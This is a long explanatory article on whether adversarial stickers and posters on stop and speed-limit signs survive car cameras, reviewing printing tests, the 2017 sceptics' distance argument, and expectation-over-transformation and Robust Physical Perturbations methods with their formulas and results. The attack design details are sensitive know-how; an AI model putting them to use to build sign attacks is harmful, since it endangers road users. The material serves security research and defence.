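# Whether adversarial perturbations on road signs survive low-resolution car cameras

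## How a car's camera reads road signs and what an adversarial perturbation is

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input designed to make a recognition model err. On a road sign, the change is physical, such as a poster, stickers or strips of tape. It usually leaves the sign legible to a driver but causes image-recognition software to misread or miss it. Researchers have been making such signs since 2017, mostly targeting stop signs and speed limit signs. People still disagree about whether the alterations would work on a real road, through a moving car's camera. Much of the disagreement is about what happens to the pattern between the sign and the software.

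Traffic sign recognition (TSR) software finds signs in the images from a camera behind the windscreen, then shows them to the driver or passes them to the driving system. TSR is now a common feature. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found it in at least thirteen.

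### From the lens to the dashboard

*SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on car cameras, describes how a camera captures an image. Light from the sign passes through the lens and lands on the sensor, a grid of light-sensitive elements. These elements cannot tell colours apart, so a mosaic of tiny colour filters covers them. In the most common layout, each two-by-two block has one red filter, one blue and two green. Some automotive sensors replace part of the mosaic with clear elements, which respond to light of any colour. In both designs, no point on the sensor measures full colour, so a pattern with fine colour detail loses some of that detail at the sensor.

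The raw readings then go to an image signal processor, which estimates the missing colours from neighbouring elements, reduces the number of brightness levels, corrects colour and tone, filters out noise and often compresses the result. *FreqAdapt* (2026), a paper on detecting objects in raw sensor data, points out that engineers tuned these steps for human viewers, and that errors and losses can build up from one step to the next.

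This processing sometimes removes an adversarial pattern, but Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) showed in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* that it can also amplify or create one. Working with image processors made for cars, they computed patterns that caused errors 92% of the time through the processor they targeted, while the same recognition model still gave the right answer behind a different processor. They used general photographs, not road signs, but the result still means that a test with one camera is weak evidence about another. Kühr and colleagues complain that researchers often test with smartphones or semi-professional cameras.

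Then comes resizing. Many networks take a smaller image than the sensor delivers, so something has to shrink or crop the frame. *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (2026) gives a typical recipe: multiply both sides of the image by

S = min(800 / width, 600 / height)

so that it fits within 800 by 600 pixels. A frame of 1920 by 1200 comes out at 800 by 500, and a sign that was 48 pixels wide is now 20. (The models in that comparison are general-purpose ones, not the networks in production cars, but the arithmetic is the same wherever the network's input is smaller than the sensor's output.) Small objects suffer most. In the simulated driving of *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), cutting the input to three quarters of its usual scale significantly increased the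 number of traffic-light violations and hardly affected lane-keeping. A distant road sign is a small object too, and the pixels on the sign, meaning its width in whichever image is under discussion, depend on distance and lens as well as on resizing.

The network turns the resized image into a list of objects with labels and positions, and other software decides what to do with the list. In the cars that Wang and colleagues tested, the display showed a new speed limit only as the car passed the sign, but it showed a stop sign before the car reached it. The display therefore doesn't show the network's output for each frame, and some cars also keep a sign in memory once they have detected it.

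### Classifiers and detectors

Two kinds of neural network can recognise a stop sign. A classifier takes an image already cropped to the sign and returns one label. A detector takes an image of the whole street, finds the sign, draws a box round it and labels the box. A car needs a detector, though some designs add a classifier that runs after it.

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) uses a detector called YOLO v2 to explain why the detector is the harder target. YOLO v2 divides the image into a 19 by 19 grid and proposes five boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all. It gives each box a confidence that the box contains some object and a probability for each of 80 kinds of object. It then discards boxes whose combined score falls below a threshold and removes duplicates among the rest.

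An adversarial pattern can fool a classifier by changing one answer about one well-framed picture. Hiding a stop sign from YOLO v2 is harder because the pattern has to hold the stop-sign score below the threshold in all 1,805 boxes at once. Eykholt and colleagues formulated this as an optimisation problem, minimising the highest stop-sign score anywhere in the grid. The pattern must also keep working as the car approaches and the sign grows and moves from cell to cell. Much of the early research reported success against classifiers, but a pattern that fools a classifier may not fool a detector and has to be tested on one separately.

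### Kinds of attack

Attacks on signs differ in how much of the sign they cover. A patch or sticker attack alters part of a real sign. A poster attack covers or replaces the whole face with a printed sheet, which gives the attacker far more surface to work with but is easier for a passer-by to notice.

Attacks also differ in aim. Hiding attacks keep the system from detecting a real sign, while appearing attacks make it detect a sign that isn't there. Eykholt and colleagues call these "disappearance" and "creation" attacks. Other attacks leave the sign detected but change its label, for example from a stop sign to a speed limit. Wang and colleagues concentrated on hiding attacks in their tests of real cars, reasoning that hiding a sign defeats the whole purpose of the product.

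In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's full design and parameters, and can calculate how to change each pixel to increase the model's error. Carmakers do not publish their networks, so an attack on a production car is normally a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the pattern on a public model and hopes the car's model makes the same mistake. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle vision, also describes methods that repeatedly query the target model and adjust the pattern based on its outputs. The survey rates the capability needed to attack a camera as low, since a printed patch in the camera's line of sight may be enough, but this rating covers access and equipment, not how often the patch works.

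### The printed images of 2016

In early research on adversarial perturbations, researchers altered an image file and gave it directly to the model, so every pixel arrived exactly as computed. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested what happened when the image passed through a printer and a camera first. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) credits them with the first demonstration that such attacks exist in the physical world.

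Their target was Inception v3, a classifier of everyday photographs, and they attacked it with full knowledge of its parameters. The simplest of their three methods, which they called "fast", takes a single step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label and J the model's error. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives the direction in which changing each pixel value increases the error. The method moves every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by the same amount ε in that direction. The other two methods take many small steps and produce subtler patterns. One of them, the "least-likely class" method, pushes the image towards the label to which the model had assigned the lowest probability.

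Kurakin and colleagues printed the altered images on an office printer, next to unaltered copies, and photographed the sheets with a handheld phone. Codes in the corners of each sheet let a program straighten the photo and crop every picture back to its original size. They used 102 randomly chosen images for each setting. In the table, the three middle columns give the share of images the model labelled correctly, so a low figure is good for the attacker. The last column gives the share of successful attacks that printing and photographing undid.

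| Method and ε | Altered file | Photo of altered print | Photo of unaltered print | Attacks undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Fast, 2 | 35.3% | 54.5% | 65.7% | 61.1% |
| Least-likely class, 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| Least-likely class, 4 | 9.8% | 75.8% | 76.8% | 90.3% |

Printing and photographing the images barely weakened the crude attack at ε = 16, but undid about 61% of its successes at ε = 2, where the changes were much fainter. The sophisticated attack worked almost perfectly on the digital images but lost most of its effect once they were printed and photographed. At ε = 4, its prints were almost as easy to recognise as unaltered ones. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the subtlety of its patterns, which depend on exact relations between pixel values that a printer and a camera do not preserve. A further experiment with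 simulated distortions fits that explanation. Changes of brightness and contrast undid few attacks, while blur, noise and image compression undid up to 80–90% of those from the many-step methods. The blur result matters most for road signs, because a distant sign loses fine detail in much the same way.

The experiment gives some support to both sides of the later argument. Many perturbations survived even though nobody had designed them to, so Kurakin and colleagues called their figures a lower bound. But the conditions were favourable. The target was a classifier, the light was ordinary indoor light, and the phone pointed roughly straight at the page. The experiment tested nothing like a sign fifty metres away. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, objects that the method seems to work only in such limited settings.

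### What printing and photographing change

One problem is that printers cannot produce every colour a screen can, and they shift many of those they do produce. Attack designers usually add a penalty for unprintable colours when calculating the perturbation. According to *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), the original penalty relies on a fixed reference palette, but the range of printable colours depends on the particular printer and material.

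Camera noise can also weaken an adversarial patch. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (Biton, Shams and colleagues, 2025) tested digital and printed patches against two detectors, using five objects, including a stop sign. Pasted into the image file, the patches cut the detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66. As stickers printed on a professional machine that costs about $35,000 and viewed from half a metre, they cut it only to 0.90. One detector's confidence in the stop sign fell from 1.00 to 0.82 with the digital patch, but only to 0.99 with the printed one.

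Biton and colleagues also report that 99% of pixels differed between the digital patches and photographs of the printed ones, and that 78% differed between successive photographs of an unmoving scene. These percentages count a pixel as different however slightly it changed, so the largest change to any pixel value is more informative. It averaged about 221 on the 255-point scale for printing and 75 for noise. In this comparison, the printer distorted the image more than the camera did, although one of the cameras was a dash camera.

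An attacker who expects these distortions can allow for them. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, repeated the 2016 experiment with a laser printer, a newer phone and a different classifier. They also included the printer and phone in the attack's calculation by printing the image, photographing it, measuring the model's error on the photograph, adjusting the file and printing again. With ε = 4, the model correctly classified three of six printed images when a many-step attack was computed on the file alone, and none when the printer and phone were included. Six images is a very small sample, and the sheets were again close to the camera, but the result suggests that much of the attack's loss of effectiveness in 2016 came from ignoring the printer and camera rather than from a fixed limit on printed attacks.

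### Driver assistance and robotaxis

In most cars with sign recognition, the function assists a human driver. If it misses a stop sign, an icon fails to appear, but the driver may still stop. Some cars react to signs automatically, which makes a miss more serious. The equipment on these cars varies a good deal. Gupta and Passerone list Tesla's current system as having 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar, the sensor that measures distance by timing laser pulses.

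A robotaxi has no driver to catch a misread sign, but it has other sensors and a stored map besides its cameras. The American robotaxi company Waymo equips its sixth-generation system with 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars (Waymo, 2024), and has announced the start of driverless operation with it (Waymo, 2026). Waymo maps stop signs before it operates in an area, and its stored maps also include speed limits. If a sticker kept the cameras from recognizing a permanent stop sign, the sign would still be on the map, but a temporary sign at roadworks might not be.

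Extra sensors help with some false signs more than others. Waymo (2021) gives the example of a stop sign reflected in a shop window, which lidar can help expose because no sign stands there. Lidar would presumably confirm that a fake sign on a real post is there, since it is a solid object. Results from a camera-only car and a robotaxi are therefore hard to compare, even when both face the same sticker.

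There are three main views on whether altered signs threaten real cars. Sceptics argue that distance, motion and low resolution erase the pattern before it can affect the network. Researchers who build the attacks reply that a pattern can survive those conditions if the designer allows for them from the start. Others argue that the outcome depends less on the camera than on the whole car: its detector, its memory of signs already detected, and any maps and other sensors it has.

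## The objection that distance and low resolution erase the perturbation

Jiajun Lu, Hussein Sibai, Evan Fabry and David Forsyth, computer scientists at the University of Illinois, made the fullest early statement of the sceptics' case in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017). They argued that a perturbed stop sign would fool a self-driving car only from a small range of distances, and that the car would read it correctly from all others. If nobody could build a perturbation that worked under most viewing conditions, they wrote, adversarial examples might be only "a curiosity with little practical impact".

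The argument rests on an older hypothesis, proposed in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015), that a neural network's tolerance for changes in an object's size and position does not extend to a perturbation laid over the object. If so, slightly rescaling the picture would stop the perturbation from working, but the network would still recognise the object.

Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016), in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, tested a similar idea on handwritten digits, though they also had cameras in autonomous cars in mind. They started with 10,000 perturbed digits, all of which the network misread, and imitated the small distortions that a scanner or camera introduces. Shifting each digit sideways by one pixel raised accuracy to 65%, and trimming the 28-pixel image to 27 pixels and stretching it back raised it to 78%. Adding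 up the network's predictions for five slightly different crops raised it to 91%. But the method had increased ε only until the network made a mistake, so these perturbations were about as weak as they could be, and small changes were enough to restore the correct answer.

### The argument in steps

Lu and colleagues applied this reasoning to a moving car:

1. A camera has a fixed resolution, so a sign covers more pixels as the car approaches, and the perturbation falls on a different arrangement of pixels at every distance.
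2. A perturbation works best at one scale and loses its effect at others.
3. The car films the sign at many scales, so the network misreads it in some frames and reads it correctly in the rest.
4. Software that takes a majority vote over recent frames therefore arrives at the right answer.

The objection depends mostly on the claim about scale. Two mechanisms could make that claim true, and an attacker can do more about one than the other.

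Misalignment with the pixel grid is one way a change in distance can defeat a perturbation. *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017), a reply by the AI company OpenAI to Lu and colleagues, gives an example. A standard perturbation made a classifier label a picture of a cat as a desktop computer, and enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 restored the right answer. On an image 300 pixels wide, that is a stretch of about half a pixel, which destroys hardly any detail but shifts the pattern slightly against the pixel grid. An attacker can try to find a pattern that tolerates such shifts, as Athalye went on to do.

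The other mechanism is loss of detail. Suppose a sign has alternating light and dark stripes, each a centimetre wide. If one pixel covers a centimetre of the sign, the camera can record the stripes. From four times as far away, one pixel covers four stripes and records their average, a flat grey. The attacker can't restore stripes that the camera never recorded, but can switch to wider ones. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, describe this mixing of colours as a general problem for adversarial patches and say that it has received little attention. It also happens when software resizes an image.

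The claim about scale has held up fairly well. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) optimised patches to tolerate changes of view, attached printed copies to seven objects, including a stop sign, a slow sign and a speed limit sign, and photographed them from many positions. Viewed nearly head-on, the patches fooled a classifier in 63% of photographs taken from less than a metre away, 61% from one to three metres and 25% from farther away. In a separate comparison inside computer reconstructions of real scenes, patches without that optimisation had almost no effect once the view changed. Lu and colleagues were therefore right about the ordinary attacks of 2017, and distance still weakens attacks designed to tolerate changes of view.

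The majority vote is less secure. Lu and colleagues proposed a simple rolling vote over successive frames. They expected attacks to be weaker at a distance, so they thought the vote would begin with a long run of correct readings, starting when the car was first close enough to detect the sign.

How much a vote helps depends on how often the attack works. If the attack succeeds in 30% of frames, independently from one frame to the next, a majority vote over nine frames is wrong about 10% of the time. If it succeeds in 60% of frames, the same vote is wrong about 73% of the time, which is worse than relying on a single frame. The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Lu and colleagues themselves observed that a detector's ordinary errors are quite random from one photograph to the next, while adversarial effects are quite consistent. Consistent errors can continue for enough consecutive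 frames to fill the whole voting window.

### Prints at 0.5 and 1.5 metres

To test the claim about scale, Lu and colleagues altered photographs of stop signs with three standard attack methods, printed them on A4 sheets and photographed the sheets from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They computed some perturbations against the detector YOLO and others against a classifier, then ran YOLO on all the photographs. They used a much larger ε than usual, which should have helped the attacks, and reported that smaller values were even less effective.

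One of their measures was the destruction rate, the name that Kurakin and colleagues had given in 2016 to the share of successful attacks that printing and photographing undid. The formula covers any change to an image:

d = Σₖ C(Xₖ) · [1 − C(Aₖ)] · C(T(Aₖ)) / Σₖ C(Xₖ) · [1 − C(Aₖ)]

Xₖ is a clean image, Aₖ is its altered version, and T is the transformation applied to the altered image. C equals 1 when the model gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. The denominator counts the images that the model gets right when clean and wrong when altered. The numerator counts those it gets right again after T.

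The table also gives relative detection, which is the number of altered prints YOLO detected as a percentage of the number of clean prints it detected from the same distance.

| Target of the attack | Measure | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO detector (iterative attack) | Relative detection | 45% | 96% |
| YOLO detector (iterative attack) | Destruction rate | 32% | 86% |
| Classifier | Relative detection | 70% | 23% |

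The iterative attack on YOLO weakened with distance, as the sceptics argue. From half a metre, YOLO detected fewer than half as many altered signs as clean ones, but from 1.5 metres the perturbation made almost no difference. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper on the 2016 printing experiment, interpreted the results differently. He told Quartz, in *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*, that the examples "do clearly interfere" with the detector, which was true from half a metre.

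The perturbations made against a classifier, by contrast, worked much better from farther away. Lu and colleagues suggested that these patterns were coarser and so remained recognisable from a distance. This is a problem for their argument, because if coarse patterns get stronger with distance, at least over this range, a majority vote need not begin with a run of correct readings. The result also suggests that distance erases fine detail rather than perturbations in general.

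Both results are less solid than the percentages suggest, because YOLO also missed most of the clean signs. From 1.5 metres it detected only 28 of the 100 clean prints in the set for the detector attack. The 96% therefore means it detected about 27 altered prints against 28 clean ones, and the destruction rate of 86% fits 24 out of 28. In the set for the classifier attack, YOLO detected about 9 of 30 clean prints, so the drop to 23% comes from detecting roughly two altered prints against nine clean ones. Two or three more detections would have changed that percentage considerably.

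The comparison between distances also has a selection problem. The 28 clean prints that YOLO could still detect from 1.5 metres were presumably the easiest in the set, with large, clear signs that may resist a perturbation better at any distance. Comparing them with the larger group that YOLO detected from half a metre mixes the effect of distance with the effect of easier signs. Following the same 28 prints at both distances would have separated the two.

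YOLO's trouble with clean signs isn't surprising. *YOLO9000* (2016), which introduced the second version of the detector, reports an average precision of 35.5 for large objects and 5.0 for small ones on a standard set of everyday photographs. The measure runs from 0 to 100 and rewards both finding objects and placing boxes accurately. The test distances also correspond to longer ones on the road, because the printed signs were smaller than real ones. A stop sign that fills the width of an A4 sheet, about 20 cm, looks as large from 1.5 metres as a 75 cm road sign does from between five and six metres. A sign that filled only part of the sheet would correspond to a longer distance. Even so, the test covered only the last part of a car's approach.

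### The road test

Lu and colleagues then printed clean and perturbed stop signs on large posters, cut them out and attached them one at a time to a real stop sign. They mounted a Logitech webcam on the windscreen of a Lincoln MKZ and drove towards the sign several times, while a computer in the car ran YOLO and recorded two frames a second.

YOLO rarely misclassified a perturbed sign. On one approach it labelled the sign a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the others. Lu and colleagues thought low resolution and the detector's natural errors, rather than the perturbation, had probably caused that mistake. Otherwise YOLO's results for the clean and perturbed prints were similar. It detected both later than it detected a real stop sign, which Lu and colleagues attributed to the prints being smaller, blurrier and less reflective.

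They attributed the attack's failure to the camera never getting close enough to pick up the perturbation before the sign left the frame. If they are right, the test supports the claim that distance erases a fine pattern, but it provides little evidence about majority voting, because there were hardly any wrong frames to outvote. It doesn't show what happens when an attack works at one distance and fails at the rest.

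Low resolution may wipe out a perturbation, but by Lu and colleagues' own account it also causes errors, such as the sports ball, without an attacker. Anyone counting a detector's mistakes on an altered sign therefore also has to count its mistakes on a clean sign under the same conditions. Two frames a second is also a coarse sample. A car travelling at 30 km/h covers about four metres between frames, so the frames could easily have missed a perturbation that worked over a stretch of two or three metres.

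Lu and colleagues did get an attack to work indoors. From about 20 cm away and at one particular angle, YOLO consistently labelled a perturbed sign a toilet while still recognising the clean one. It recognised both from other positions between 20 cm and two metres. They took this as a hint that a perturbation's effect may depend on angle as well as distance, which would give a passing car more chances to recognise the sign correctly. They called the experiment simple and left a proper test for later.

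The biggest limitation is that nobody had designed these perturbations to work at more than one distance. The attack on YOLO was also poorly targeted. It tried to disturb YOLO's whole output, including the positions of its boxes, and Lu and colleagues acknowledged that this wasted effort on changes unrelated to hiding a stop sign. The standard attacks did not survive changes of distance, but the tests cannot rule out that another attack would. Forsyth was much more modest than the paper's title when he told Quartz that the paper had examined a small question, whether straightforward adversarial examples would work on self-driving cars, and that the correct conclusion was "more research is needed".

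### Another team's signs, October 2017

Meanwhile, a team that included Ivan Evtimov and Kevin Eykholt had altered stop signs with posters and stickers so that classifiers misread them from several distances and angles, which seemed to answer the sceptics directly. In response, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on that team's images and videos. Faster R-CNN first proposes boxes that may contain an object and then classifies the contents of each.

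In the low-resolution videos, both detectors found signs altered with posters or stickers about as well as real ones. Both did worse as the signs got smaller, and YOLO began to fail considerably earlier than Faster R-CNN. When Evtimov's team supplied the same videos at full resolution, YOLO improved and Faster R-CNN accurately detected even small, distant signs. Lu and colleagues said the effects were so strong that there was "no point in significance testing", but they gave no frame counts, so a modest drop in detection is hard to rule out.

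The extra detail in the full-resolution videos helped the detectors and gave the attack no visible advantage. If low resolution had been protecting the detectors, the alterations should have started to work once the video had more detail, so something other than resolution must explain most of this failure. One possible explanation is that Evtimov's team had computed the patterns for two road-sign classifiers, so the attack had to transfer to the detectors.

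Lu and colleagues looked for the explanation in the difference between classifiers and detectors. In the other team's tests, the classifier received each photograph cropped to the sign and resized to 32 by 32 pixels. The description lacked details of the cropping, but Lu and colleagues suspected that the crops were tight. After tight cropping and resizing, near and distant signs fill the same small square, so their size hardly varies in the classifier's input, and much of the slant disappears too. Success from several distances would then be weak evidence that the pattern tolerates changes of scale.

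This criticism is fair, but it applies more to misalignment than to loss of detail. Enlarging a distant sign to fill a square does not restore detail the camera did not record, so the tests with distant signs still checked whether the pattern survived blurring.

They also objected to the 32-by-32 input itself. Almost every pixel in a tight crop is evidence for a stop sign, so when the crop has few pixels, an attacker may need to change fewer of them to confuse the classifier. The version of YOLO they described divides an image of 448 by 448 pixels into a 7-by-7 grid, so each of its predictions draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels. This comparison supports their case less than it seems to, because the classifier's 32 pixels all lie on the sign, while YOLO's 64 span a fixed piece of the street, and a distant sign may fill only a small part of it. A pattern that fools a classifier through a 32-pixel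 image also cannot depend on very fine detail. If the sign is at least 32 pixels wide in the image, a shortage of pixels is probably not what stopped the pattern from fooling YOLO.

Their remaining objections concern how detectors work. A detector places its boxes imprecisely, so the pattern's position within the box varies, and the pattern has to work in every position. A detector also processes the sign's surroundings, which a tight crop removes.

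Lu and colleagues also had a more theoretical doubt. A network that does well on ordinary test images cannot be making mistakes on many of them, so adversarial images must be rare. But a pattern that keeps working as the distance and two viewing angles vary requires a three-dimensional family of images, all of which the network gets wrong. They saw no obvious reason for a network's mistakes to match the way a sign looks from a moving car. Training on many views of each object might give the mistakes that structure, but they wanted compelling evidence before they believed it, and found it simpler to suppose that cropping had removed the variation. The weak point in this reasoning is that such families can be rare and an attacker still needs only one that a deliberate search can find.

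Lu and colleagues claimed that nobody had yet produced a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune. By December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry had produced one themselves, as they reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*.

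## The reply that a perturbation can be designed for changing distance and resolution

Athalye's post for OpenAI came out on 17 July 2017, about a week after Lu and colleagues' first paper. Athalye accepted that standard perturbations fail when the picture changes size, but attributed this to how they were computed. There is no reason to expect a perturbation optimised for a single view to work in any other, so an attacker who wants it to work over a range of distances has to include that range in the calculation.

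The post did this by attacking a large group of classifiers, each of which randomly rescaled the picture before labelling it. A perturbation that fools the whole group works at every scale the group covers. Athalye then added random rotations, shifts, noise and changes of brightness, and found a single picture that still fooled the classifier under all of them. The rescaling version worked even when it could change only the pixels of the cat and not the background. That restriction matters for road signs because an attacker can't repaint whatever is behind a sign.

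### Expectation over transformation

In the paper that followed, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, the method got a general form and a name, expectation over transformation. It searches for the altered image x′ that maximises

E [ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖ ]

x is the original image, y* is the wrong label the attacker wants, and t is a random transformation, such as a change of size, angle or lighting. P is the probability that the model gives the transformed image the label y*, and E is the average over the transformations the attacker allows for. The second part is a penalty for visible change, weighted by λ. It compares the altered and original images after the same transformation, using a colour scale (LAB) on which equal distances look roughly equally different to people.

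Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the program estimates it. At each step it draws a few random transformations, applies them to the current image, works out how changing each pixel would affect the result, and adjusts the image slightly in the direction that helps most on average. Then it draws new transformations and repeats. This is practical because each pixel in a resized or rotated view is a weighted sum of pixels in the original, so the program can calculate how each pixel in the original pattern affects the model's error.

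Athalye and colleagues tried the method on 1,000 everyday photographs, choosing a random wrong label for each, and tested each result under 1,000 new random transformations. On average, the classifier gave the chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time and the right label 0.9% of the time. It labelled the unaltered photographs correctly 70% of the time under the same transformations.

They also 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with adversarial surfaces and took 100 photographs of each from many positions. The classifier labeled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in two. It labeled the baseball an espresso in 59 and a baseball in ten. When it didn't give the intended label, it often gave a related one, such as "revolver" for the turtle or "coffee" for the baseball. This is a problem for a majority vote across frames, because the classifier may still be wrong in frames where the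 attack misses its target label.

The same reasoning weakens defences that shift, crop or rescale the image before classifying it, as Graese and colleagues did with handwritten digits. An attacker who knows about the defence can average over its random changes when designing the perturbation. Athalye and colleagues report that follow-up work broke several published defences this way.

These results disprove the claim that a perturbation can work at only one scale. They are weaker evidence about a car's approach, because the range of sizes was narrow. The flat images varied in scale from 0.9 to 1.4, and the simulated camera's distance from the solid objects varied by only 20%. A sign grows eightfold in the image as a car drives from 40 feet away to 5 feet.

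Athalye and colleagues found that the more transformations a perturbation has to tolerate, the larger it generally has to be. By their measure of colour difference, the solid objects, which had to work from every side, needed changes about a hundred times larger than the flat photographs did. The method gives no guarantee outside the chosen range of transformations, and if that range is too wide, no perturbation will work. It was therefore unclear whether the face of a road sign has room for a pattern that works throughout a car's approach.

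### Robust Physical Perturbations

Over the same months, the team whose stop signs Lu and colleagues later ran through two detectors was working on road signs directly. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017), they introduced a method called Robust Physical Perturbations. The version they published in 2018 searches for the perturbation δ that minimises

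λ · ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + averageᵢ J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), y* )

where f is the classifier and J is its error measured against the wrong label y*. A low J therefore means that the classifier confidently gives the answer the attacker wants.

M is the mask, a grid of ones and zeros that marks where the attacker may change the sign. It covers the whole face of the sign for a poster attack and a few regions for a sticker attack. To place the stickers, the team first ran the calculation over the whole sign with a size penalty that favours large changes in a few places. The changes that remained showed where the classifier was most sensitive. The team then drew a mask over those places and ran the calculation again with a penalty that spreads the change more evenly.

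The first term, λ · ‖M · δ‖, is the size penalty. Raising λ gives a fainter pattern, which the team wanted for its posters, and lowering it allows the bold black and white blocks of its stickers. NPS is the non-printability score, taken from earlier work on glasses frames that fool face recognition. For each colour in the pattern, the score multiplies its distances from every colour in a printable palette. The product is zero if the colour matches one in the palette and grows as the colour moves away from all of them.

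The last term averages over views and serves the same purpose as expectation over transformation. Some of the images xᵢ are photographs of a real sign at different distances, at different angles and in different light. The others are synthetic variations, made by cropping the photographs, changing their brightness or distorting their shape. The photographs include effects that are hard to simulate, and the synthetic images add variety without requiring more photographs. The 2017 version relied on photographs alone, and Athalye and colleagues objected that taking and preparing many of them for each attack may be expensive or even infeasible.

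If the sign in photograph xᵢ is small and tilted, the alignment function Tᵢ shrinks and tilts the pattern to match before adding it. Without Tᵢ, the calculation would paste the same flat, front-facing pattern onto every photograph, and the average would include views that no camera could record.

Of these parts, averaging over views most extends the range of distances at which the pattern works, and Yuan and Zhang's comparison in reconstructed scenes supports this. In their tests, the printability score mainly affected how well the pattern would print, and a size penalty could limit the pattern's strength without much reducing the range of positions from which it worked.

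### Why averaging favours large shapes

Neither formula requires large shapes, but the averaging tends to produce them. Suppose a sign is far enough away that each pixel covers a four-centimetre square of its face. A black one-centimetre square on a white background fills a sixteenth of a pixel and darkens it by about 16 of the 255 brightness levels. If the small square is only 16 levels darker than its surroundings, the pixel changes by one level, and camera noise will hide the difference. A black four-centimetre square darkens a whole pixel by 255 levels if it lines up with the pixel grid. If it doesn't, it darkens up to four neighbouring pixels by smaller amounts.

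During the optimisation, each sampled view contributes a change to the pattern. Near views strongly affect fine detail, and distant views barely affect it. The pixel grid also falls slightly differently in each view, so the changes to a small dot often cancel out. A large shape covers several pixels in most views, so the changes to it tend to add up. High contrast helps because the sampled views include darker, lighter and noisier versions of the scene, in which faint differences disappear first.

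Patches can depend heavily on fine texture. In *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023), an ordinary patch succeeded 89.4% of the time. Shifting all its colours by the same amount barely changed that rate (90.8%), but a slight blur that mixed each pixel with its immediate neighbours cut it to 47.8%.

A large shape that works best up close may not work best at a distance. Cheng, Hu and colleagues encountered this conflict in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, when they designed patterns to hide people from detectors. An attacker can use both coarse and fine detail at short range, but only coarse detail remains at long range, so they reserved the coarse part of the pattern for distant views. They optimised the pattern mostly on distant images first, then mostly on near ones, with a penalty for changing the existing coarse part.

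Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, use a similar order for objects meant to mislead a robot arm with a camera on its wrist. They start with views from far away and move gradually closer, over starting distances of 25 to 80 cm. They do this for the same reason, that optimising for all distances at once often makes the near and far goals conflict. Neither study involved road signs, but both support the sceptics on one point, that a pattern has to meet conflicting requirements at different distances, and a plain average over all of them may give a compromise that is weaker at each.

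The simulated views also have to be accurate. Researchers usually imitate distance by shrinking the pattern in software, but Cheng and colleagues found that the result looks less like a real photograph as the distance grows. In a real photograph, air scatters light and shifts colours towards the colour of the sky. The camera's optics and sensor blur the pattern, and the camera's software then sharpens the picture and adjusts the contrast. A pattern optimised on shrunken copies is therefore partly optimised for the wrong images. Yuan and Zhang found a related problem with angles. Tests that only warped a flat picture of a patch predicted high success from close, slanting positions where the printed patch almost never worked.

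This gives the sceptics a better argument than they made in 2017. An attacker can average only over conditions they can imitate or photograph.

### Tests from 5 to 40 feet and from a moving car

Evtimov and colleagues tested their signs on two classifiers they had trained themselves. LISA-CNN was a small network that distinguished 17 common American signs and labelled 91% of its test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN, trained on a German collection, reached 95.7%. The team had no German stop signs to alter, so it replaced the stop signs in that collection with American ones.

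The stationary test used 15 camera positions, 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) from the sign. At 5 feet the angles ranged from head-on to 60 degrees, but at 25 feet and beyond every view was head-on. For the drive-by test, the team fixed a smartphone to a car, started filming about 250 feet (76 metres) from the sign and drove towards it along a straight track at up to 20 mph. They then took every tenth frame, cropped it to the sign and classified it. Using every fifteenth frame made no significant difference.

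The table gives the share of images in which the classifier labeled a stop sign as the speed limit sign the attackers had chosen, which was 45 for LISA-CNN and 80 for GTSRB-CNN.

| Attack | Classifier | Stationary views | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint poster | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | not tested |
| Abstract-art stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
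| Abstract-art stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

LISA-CNN recognised the clean stop sign in every stationary view and every drive-by frame, so its ordinary errors can't explain its results.

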